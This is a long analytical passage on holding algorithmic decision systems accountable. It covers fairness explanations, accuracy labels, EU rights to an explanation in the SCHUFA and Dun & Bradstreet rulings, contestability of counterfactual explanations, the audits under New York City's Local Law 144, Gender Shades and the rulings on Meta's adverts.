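A deployer could also warn users about a model's bias when they make a decision. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried this with 48 Americans who had no expertise in parole. Each participant granted or denied parole in 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The order of the three conditions varied. The researchers built the cases from the COMPAS data and used each criminal history for Black and White men and women, so that neither race nor sex predicted who would reoffend.

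The researchers calculated the absolute gap between each participant's results for Black and White candidates. The average gap in parole denials fell from 27 points when participants decided alone to 19 with the AI and 14 with the AI and the charts. The gap between men and women fell from 23 to 12. Seven of the ten fairness measures improved significantly across the conditions, while accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the AI's recommendations without the charts and 56.6% with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.305). They also found the system harder to use with the charts.

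Unfortunately, the number of decisions could explain the smaller racial gap in denials. In the first condition, each participant judged four Black and four White candidates, so changing one decision moved the gap by 25 points. Someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would be unbiased but would still usually show a gap. With n candidates of each race, the average size of that gap is

$$\frac{1}{4^n}\binom{2n}{n}$$

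The results are very close to what this formula gives:

| Condition | Decisions | Measured gap in denials | Gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With AI | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With AI and bias charts | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect. The close match in the table makes that hard to accept, at least for this measure. Giving people the same number of decisions in every condition would settle whether the unequal numbers matter.

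The charts and recommendations were also simulated. A random-number generator supplied the bias figures, and the AI's advice was right exactly half the time, so participants had nothing to gain by following it. Even if the charts did make people fairer, the experiment couldn't show that an accurate chart helps people correct a real model's bias. The similar agreement rates also can't show how people would treat advice that was usually right.

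### Labels in a market with bad systems

Labels, certificates and disclosures are meant to help people choose between systems. In what economists call a market for lemons, buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created such a market with 330 people in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* Participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

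Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw accuracy labels. Every good system had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the bad ones. The bad systems with high-accuracy labels represented systems that score well in tests but fail in use because of poor data. In a real case, the first Epic sepsis model had impressive published results that outside testers couldn't match.

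The labels had no significant effect on how often people delegated, but they led people to choose better systems. How much a label can help depends on how common bad systems are. If three of the ten systems are bad, seven of the eight with high labels are good, but if nine are bad, only one of the four with high labels is good.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a bad system, choosing at random | Chance of a bad system, choosing among high labels | Extra correct answers per ten decisions in the experiment |
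|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 12.5% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 60% | 33% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Without labels, participants had to rely on feedback after every decision about whether it was right, but this didn't significantly improve their estimates of how many systems were bad. They delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common.

Another 30 participants saw each system's accuracy and data quality, which let them identify with certainty the one good system in a market with nine bad ones. They got about three more answers right per ten decisions than people without labels, but they still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. By not delegating more, they lost the equivalent of about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI.

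These labels were easier to use than real ones would be. The researchers made sure every system had a true label, whereas a seller can choose which results to publish. Erlei and colleagues review disclosure in other markets. Makers of healthy foods tend to publish nutrition facts voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy ones often don't, so compulsory labels reveal more. Hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards for health care influenced patients' choices but also encouraged providers to select their patients. An AI company could similarly choose easy test cases. Experiments with certificates suggest that buyers will pay more for quality when a credible third party has verified it.

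Only those who choose the system can use such labels. A bank could compare two vendors' models, but its applicants would have to accept whichever model the bank bought.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Almost none of the evidence on AI here comes from deployed systems. The speed-dating predictions and parole decisions did not affect anyone's dating life or release from prison. Yin and colleagues compared no bonus with a bonus of ten cents, and they warn that their finding about stakes may not hold for doctors making life-or-death decisions. The restaurant and health-care studies concern real markets but not AI.

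Erlei and colleagues cite two studies of experts using AI systems of known quality, with differing results. In one, by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists made better decisions when the AI's signal was certain but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain. In the other, by Reverberi and colleagues, endoscopists combined AI advice with their own judgement rationally.

Companies could learn much more from live tests. Li and Aral note that only search companies can test designs like theirs on live searches, and that these companies are unlikely to publish the results. A bank is in a similar position. It could show confidence scores to a random half of its loan officers for a year, then compare how often the two groups overruled the model and how many of their loans went bad.

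## Whether an explanation lets a person challenge a decision

A loan officer uses an explanation to decide whether to follow a model, but an applicant the bank has refused needs one to find out whether she can get the decision changed.

### The European rights

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can at least demand that a human step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets applicants ask for their data and for "meaningful information about the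 logic involved".

Neither article mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision. That phrase comes from recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself, so legal scholars argued for years about whether the right existed.

A bank often buys its credit scores from an agency such as Germany's SCHUFA. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Bristows'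 *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Article 22 may still not cover a bank whose staff really weigh the score against other evidence.

The Court settled the argument about explanations in a dispute over a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An operator refused the contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency pleaded trade secrecy, but a court ruled against it in 2019. However, the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting",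 and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

CK went back to court, where an expert recommended giving her the formula, her data, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which that value would stay the same. The expert also recommended that the agency give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed a "genuine right to an explanation", but held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the system is, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have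 changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation. The agency must also explain why its actual result differed from the one it had reported to her.

A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The applicant may never see the most important material, but someone independent of the company will have examined it.

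The judgment came more than five years after CK's first victory in court, and the Vienna court still had to apply it. We can't tell from one dispute how most requests turn out, but few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

For loans, Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) goes further, because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. A lender therefore can't avoid it by giving a loan officer the final say. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

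Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives a person significantly harmed by a decision the right to ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including credit scoring, but applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

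In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the EU AI Act, which made the starting date of Article 86 less clear. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 86 keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

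### Recourse and contestability

The imaginary lender refused an applicant who scored 0.74 against a threshold of 0.8. It would have approved her if she had owed less or had spent, say, seven years in her job instead of four.

If she accepts the decision, her recourse is to pay down the debt or wait three years, then apply again. Contestability is her ability to show that the lender was wrong to refuse her and to have the refusal reversed. Suppose she has worked at her job for seven years and the lender's record is out of date. The counterfactual about her job, which would have told her how to qualify later if the record were correct, is then evidence that she should have the loan now.

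Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways the refusal could be wrong. First, she might have repaid. If the estimate is right, about three in four applicants like her would, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. Second, the model might have underestimated her. If people with her characteristics actually repay more than 80% of the time, the lender broke its own rule by refusing her. They judge decisions by the lender's own standards because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender can't easily dismiss an argument based on its own rules.

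### Why an error nearby is not enough

Many scholars have hoped that people could contest decisions whose explanations conflict with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a conflict in German credit data. Their model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. If larger loans are riskier, at least one decision must be wrong. But the lender could reply that the mistake would be approving the larger loan, not refusing the smaller one.

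They prove the general point with a small artificial example. Suppose the lender knows only each applicant's savings index, and the true chance of repayment rises steadily with it. The lender wants to approve everyone whose chance is above 50%. Its model's estimates are double the true chance in the lower half of the index, then fall as the index rises through the upper half. The table applies this model to four applicants.

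| True chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 27% | 54% | Refuse | Approve |
| 73% | 54% | Approve | Approve |
| 80% | 40% | Approve | Refuse |

The first applicant learns that the model would have approved someone with slightly higher savings. She objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. She is right, but the correct decision was to refuse both. The last applicant learns that the model would have approved someone with slightly lower savings. She was wrongly refused, but her counterfactual doesn't prove it, because the lender could again say that it should have refused both.

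The paper proves a similar limit for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts that almost guarantees the model's decision. Even if the person's intuition is correct, its conflict with the explanation proves only that the model makes an error on some case similar to hers, and most models make such errors.

This argument is sound, but the German example may make such conflicts look more common than they are. It came from a decision tree that the researchers let grow without limit. The tree was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time on the same data.

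### Three stronger grounds

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision.

The first is disagreement between equally good models. A different random seed could have given the lender another model from Rudin's Rashomon set, the many models that perform about equally well. Suppose the lender trains 100 of them, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If she should be approved, 70 are wrong about her, and if she should be refused, 30 are wrong. So a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

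$$\text{chance of a wrong decision} \ge \min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

This assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

The formula does not show that the refusal had a 30% chance of being wrong, because the applicant already knows that the lender's model refused her. If refusal was right, the 30 mistaken models are ones the lender didn't use. She would have a much better case if 90 of the 100 models approved her and the lender happened to pick one of the ten that refused her. Even if all the models agreed, they could still be wrong if they were trained on the same faulty labels.

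Incorrect data give the applicant a stronger ground for a challenge. If she proves that she has been in her job for seven years, and the model approves her once the record is corrected, the lender can't uphold the refusal without questioning its own model. She can find such errors only if she sees the data the lender used, and she needs the model's output for the corrected data to show that the errors affected the decision. The researchers therefore recommend letting people test a limited number of alternative inputs.

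The third ground is evidence the model never considered. The researchers' example is a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and handwritten notes. The applicant might bring ten years of rent receipts. The paper proves that an ideal decision-maker who uses additional facts makes no more mistakes on average than one who ignores them. But the lender has no model that includes rent receipts, so the applicant has to argue that they would raise her chance of repayment from 0.74 to above 0.8. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker sees the additional facts for everyone, whereas real applicants will send only what helps them.

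Freiesleben and colleagues cautiously argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all this evidence. In CK's case, the CJEU confirmed the right to see one's own data but did not mention rival models or test queries. The researchers acknowledge that lenders may object to the cost and to revealing proprietary information.

### What counterfactuals can still do

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) offer a limited defence of counterfactuals. They require only that the evidence be strong enough to make the lender review a decision, not to overturn it. By that standard, the applicant who would have been approved if she had asked for 38 more has a good case for review. The two papers are less opposed than they seem, because an error in a similar case can justify a review without determining its result.

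When the complaint is discrimination, a counterfactual can show that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose a rejected job applicant learns that he would have had an interview if he had been white. He doesn't need to show that he would have been good at the job, because the employer had no right to let his race affect the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left such ethical grounds aside, so their proofs don't rule out this kind of challenge.

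However, he has to receive the right counterfactual. Changing only his race or only his sex might make no difference, while changing both gets him the interview. Even with only one alternative for each, three protected characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give over a thousand. Many models also leave out race and nationality, as Amsterdam's welfare model did. Changing a characteristic that isn't an input to the model will never alter its output, even if other inputs act as proxies for it.

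The view that explanations can't show a decision was wrong is harder to defend when the data are incorrect. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. If the bank tells her the ratio that would have got her approved, and her real ratio is already lower, she knows the record is wrong. So an explanation can expose an error in her own case, not only in similar ones. But the bank could just as well have told her that a higher income would have been enough, which would not have revealed the error. Showing her the record and asking whether it was correct would be simpler and more reliable. Even when the explanation leads her to the mistake, she needs proof of her real debts and income to overturn the decision.

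A counterfactual can also show a person which missing evidence to bring. In another of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that it would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The likely reason is that vegan diets often contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that has given him too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. But he needs some medical knowledge to see this.

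A company that wants to avoid challenges can choose counterfactuals that reveal nothing useful. Huang and Grote therefore recommend letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone who asked enough might reconstruct the model or extract other people's data. The case worker would also have to be paid, so counterfactuals would lose much of their appeal as a cheap solution.

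### True reasons that lead to another refusal

Organisations increasingly use language models to write the explanations people receive. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested whether such explanations help when written rules, not a learned model, decide the case. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets over the 100,000-dollar limit and also owns a suitable home. Either is enough for refusal. The language model Gemma-4-12B correctly wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit, but if the family reduced its assets below the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

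The study used seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 artificial denials. A program then checked whether changing only the facts cited in an explanation could get the same request approved. When a denial has several independent reasons, an explanation passes only if it cites at least one changeable fact from each. In six of the seven rule sets, when a denial had several reasons, citing just one was not enough to pass in at least 95% of cases.

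| Language models | Explanations that passed, for denials with several reasons |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44% to 97% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92% to 99% |

The commercial models did well, but their average fell to 84% when four or more reasons applied. The test is also lenient, because an explanation only has to cite the right facts to pass. When 13 of the models, mostly small ones, addressed the applicant directly, the changes they proposed led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases.

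Checking whether the reasons were true didn't reveal the problem. Explanations passed 49% of the time when they fully stated one reason and 48% of the time when they fully stated none. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, predicted poorly which explanations would pass when asked whether their reasons were correct (AUC 0.62), but very well when asked whether acting on them would work (AUC 0.97). An organisation that reviews its refusal letters only for accuracy could therefore approve many that are useless.

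The test measured recourse, meaning whether changing the cited facts would lead to approval, and no human applicants read the explanations. But incomplete reasons would cause the same problem for someone contesting a decision. If the housing authority had overstated the family's assets, the family could prove the mistake and still be refused because of the home. Contesting may also be the only option for some people. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of the simulated denials with several reasons left the applicant nothing she could reasonably change. Because the cases were simulated, these figures don't show how common such denials are in practice.

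US lending rules require a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and according to official guidance, giving more than four is unlikely to help. Arunkumar V notes that a lender could follow that guidance and still leave out a reason that is enough by itself for refusal.

The simplest remedy was to ask the language model for every rule that caused the denial. This raised the pass rates of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking three small models what the person should change made almost no difference. An organisation that has its rules in a program can do better by computing all the reasons and giving them to the language model. With those reasons, the same three models passed 95% of the time on average.

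## Whether audits and rules make institutions answer for their systems

An applicant who contests a refusal can at best get that refusal reversed. An audit checks a system against stated criteria and can cover everyone the system has assessed, so it may reveal problems that no single applicant could see. Somebody has to decide which systems to audit, what to measure, which data to use and who sees the result. An audit produces accountability in Bovens's sense only if a person or institution can also question the deployer about the result and impose a consequence.

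### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool beforehand.

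The city chose the measure. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate for a group}}{\text{selection rate for the most selected group}}$$

For the imaginary lender, group B's impact ratio is 66/78, or 0.85. The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. When a tool scores candidates but leaves the selection to the employer, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

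New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, a hypothetical tool that scores candidates for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33, far below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule. An employer could publish this result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws, enforced by other bodies, would still apply.

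| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the law covers a tool | The employer |
| Which auditor to hire | The employer or the tool's vendor |
| What to measure | The city |
| Which data to use | The employer, vendor and auditor, within the city's rules |
| Where to publish the result | The employer, on its own website |
| Whether to penalise a missing audit | The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
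| Whether to penalise discrimination | Other agencies and the courts |

The first row matters most. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight would not need an audit, even if another employer using the same software would.

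### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for audits in late 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, they found 14 reports.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have put the report where nobody can find it. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The paper calls this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

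The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold an audit. The largest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case.

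Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published an audit. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

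In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the first study's count of nine low ratios, because each report contains many ratios and the nine could be spread over nine of the 13 separate reports. Some low ratios come from very small groups. In another of the city's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women pass the screening, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. If one more had passed, the ratio would have been 0.90.

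### What the audits left out

An employer without enough real data may use test data instead, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so they could favour a group only by chance, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Most audits of real applicants had gaps. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation leaves those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x more applicants are of unknown group, the true selection rate must lie in this range:

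$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose the lender had another 50 applicants whose group it didn't know. If all of them belonged to group B and the lender refused them all, it would have approved 264 of group B's 450 applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If it approved them all, the ratio would be 0.89. So the lender could publish a ratio of 0.85 and still fail the four-fifths rule.

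With this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

For tools that give scores, the median is a poor substitute for the employer's real threshold. If two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 from each group score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 from one group and 5 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

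### Bias that disappears in the average

The law also lets an auditor pool data from different jobs and employers, which can hide disparities within a single job. In Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana of Chapman University gives the example of a model that selects too many members of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of job. The tool passes 40 members of group A for each kind, but 60 members of group B for warehouse jobs and 20 for finance jobs. Overall it passes 80 of 200 applicants from each group, so the ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's is 1.00. For finance jobs alone, the ratio is 0.50.

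Bommasani and Bana (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this pattern in 4 million real applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. They judged each position separately, as US employment law does. Of the applications that Black applicants submitted, 25.9% went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black people. The figure for Asian applicants was 14.7%. eWeek's *Stanford Study* identifies the vendor as Pymetrics and reports that only about one position in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions must therefore have drawn more than their share of Black applicants' applications.

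The applications date from 2018 to 2022, before Local Law 144 took effect, so this is not a test of audits under the law. But it does show that the pattern in Bana's example occurs in practice and that an audit that pools jobs could miss it.

Bommasani and Bana also found that, among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. No audit of a single employer could detect this harm, because it appears only across employers, and each employer's own results might look acceptable.

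### How the city enforced the law

In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner responsible for Local Law 144, told a city council committee that her department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill this gap. She also said that it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected candidates seldom know that a tool screened them, let alone whether the law covers it.

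Complaining was also difficult. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it was about.

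The department had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the publication of results. Nobody has proved these violations, and a single company may account for several of them. The 32 names came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit, so checking them could not reveal an employer that owed an audit and published nothing.

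The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more technical help. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's on the main figures.

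The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), city agencies' own use of AI is harder to check because the city relies on the agencies to report it.

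### Enforcement or measurement

One explanation for why there are so few audits is weak enforcement. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, nobody has systematically checked, and publishing a bad result is riskier than publishing nothing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file an audit with the agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. Outsiders could then at least see which employers admit to using such tools.

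Stricter enforcement of the present rule would produce more audits with the same faults. An auditor can legally pool unrelated jobs, count scores above the median and leave out everyone of unknown race. Even a correctly calculated impact ratio compares only selection rates, so it can't show whether the tool rejects good candidates, and a perfect model's ratio can fall below 0.8. The required ratios also cover only race and sex, although older and disabled candidates have long faced discrimination too.

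The choice of measure seems to be the deeper problem. A better-funded department could check more employers right away, but it would need new rules to make the audits informative. Even with both changes, this law would not require an employer with a terrible ratio to do anything about it.

### Gender Shades

Outsiders have sometimes achieved more without any audit law. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. They reported the errors for each combination of sex and skin colour. The programs rarely misclassified lighter-skinned men but often misclassified darker-skinned women.

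Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First test (2017) | Second test (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study improved greatly, and the two companies added in the second test had higher error rates than any of them. This suggests that public exposure made a difference, although the companies differed in other ways and some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The second test also used the same photographs, so it doesn't measure how much the programs improved on other faces.

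Unlike in the New York audits, the researchers chose the systems, the measure and the data, and they published the results under the companies' names. No authority could penalize the companies, but they risked losing customers and damaging their reputations. This kind of pressure works best on a product that outsiders can buy and test. It would be harder for them to run 1,270 invented applicants through a bank's private credit model. Equal accuracy also doesn't settle whether a system should exist, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guesses people's sex.

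### Rulings on Facebook's job adverts

The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook by buying job adverts without targeting either sex. Facebook's algorithm showed the adverts for mechanics mostly to men and those for jobs such as receptionist or nursery worker mostly to women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that this was unlawful sex discrimination by Facebook's owner, Meta. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year.

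Neither body can force Meta to comply. Their rulings established that an advertising algorithm can discriminate even when no advertiser intends it, which is useful to anyone who later sues. But they are weak evidence that a ruling changes a system.

A US case led Meta to change how it shows housing adverts. The Justice Department had accused the company of discrimination, and in a settlement of June 2022 Meta agreed to build a system to correct it. The system compares the people who have seen an advert with the wider audience the advertiser made eligible, then adjusts who sees it next. The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, the difference between the two audiences be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer checked the figures, and a federal court could enforce the agreement until June 2026.

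Meta's fine was only about $115,000, so the money can hardly have mattered much. The settlement also gave the company a measurable target, someone to check its compliance, and a court to answer to. Local Law 144 provides neither a measurable target nor a court to answer to for biased results.

### A score that nobody could check

Houston's school district used to judge teachers partly by a score that a private company, SAS, calculated from their pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and the teachers' union sued. The union's expert had some access to the system but could not reproduce the scores.

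In May 2017 a federal judge let the central claim go to trial. He reasoned that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, so the district might be taking away their jobs without due process. The scores also depended on one another, and the district had said that correcting one would mean recalculating them all. The two sides settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while teachers had no way to verify them.

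The union argued that nobody outside the company could check the scores, so it didn't have to prove that any particular score was wrong. This argument can mainly be used against public bodies, because the constitutional right to due process doesn't bind private employers or banks.

Job seekers who sue private companies usually have to show discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man who says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that a vendor that screens applicants acts as the employers' agent. She has not decided whether the software discriminates. The plaintiffs in another suit argue instead that candidate scores from a company called Eightfold are a kind of consumer report, so Eightfold should have to follow the disclosure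 rules that apply to credit agencies (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*).

### Whether human overseers correct a system

Many rules rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that such policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because the human appears to provide the safeguard the systems lack.

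Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they got. Job-centre staff could change the category, but the digital rights group Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The program relied on a short questionnaire, so its accuracy probably does not explain the low rate. Poland abandoned the system in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against part of it.

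When people do overrule a model, the results may get worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that gave managers the results of a hiring test. The managers who most often went against the test's recommendation hired employees who left sooner. In Kentucky, judges received a risk score and a bail recommendation for each defendant. Alex Albright found that they overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with similar scores.

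Overseers can catch a system's mistakes, however. Call screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong scores, and they had other evidence to check the scores against. A person who has only the model's inputs has much less evidence for judging its output. Reviewing cases individually also can't reveal a difference in error rates between groups. In Amsterdam, finding that difference required counting wrong flags.

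Responsibility may still fall on the person overseeing the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at her phone, so the blame was partly deserved. But Uber had designed a job in which one person watched a mostly reliable machine for hours, and US accident investigators also criticised the company's safety culture.

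A loan officer who refuses an application on a model's advice could end up in a similar position. If the bank gives her two minutes per case and only the model's score, her sign-off does little to protect the applicant and makes it harder to see that the bank chose the model, the threshold and the workload.

### The European rules

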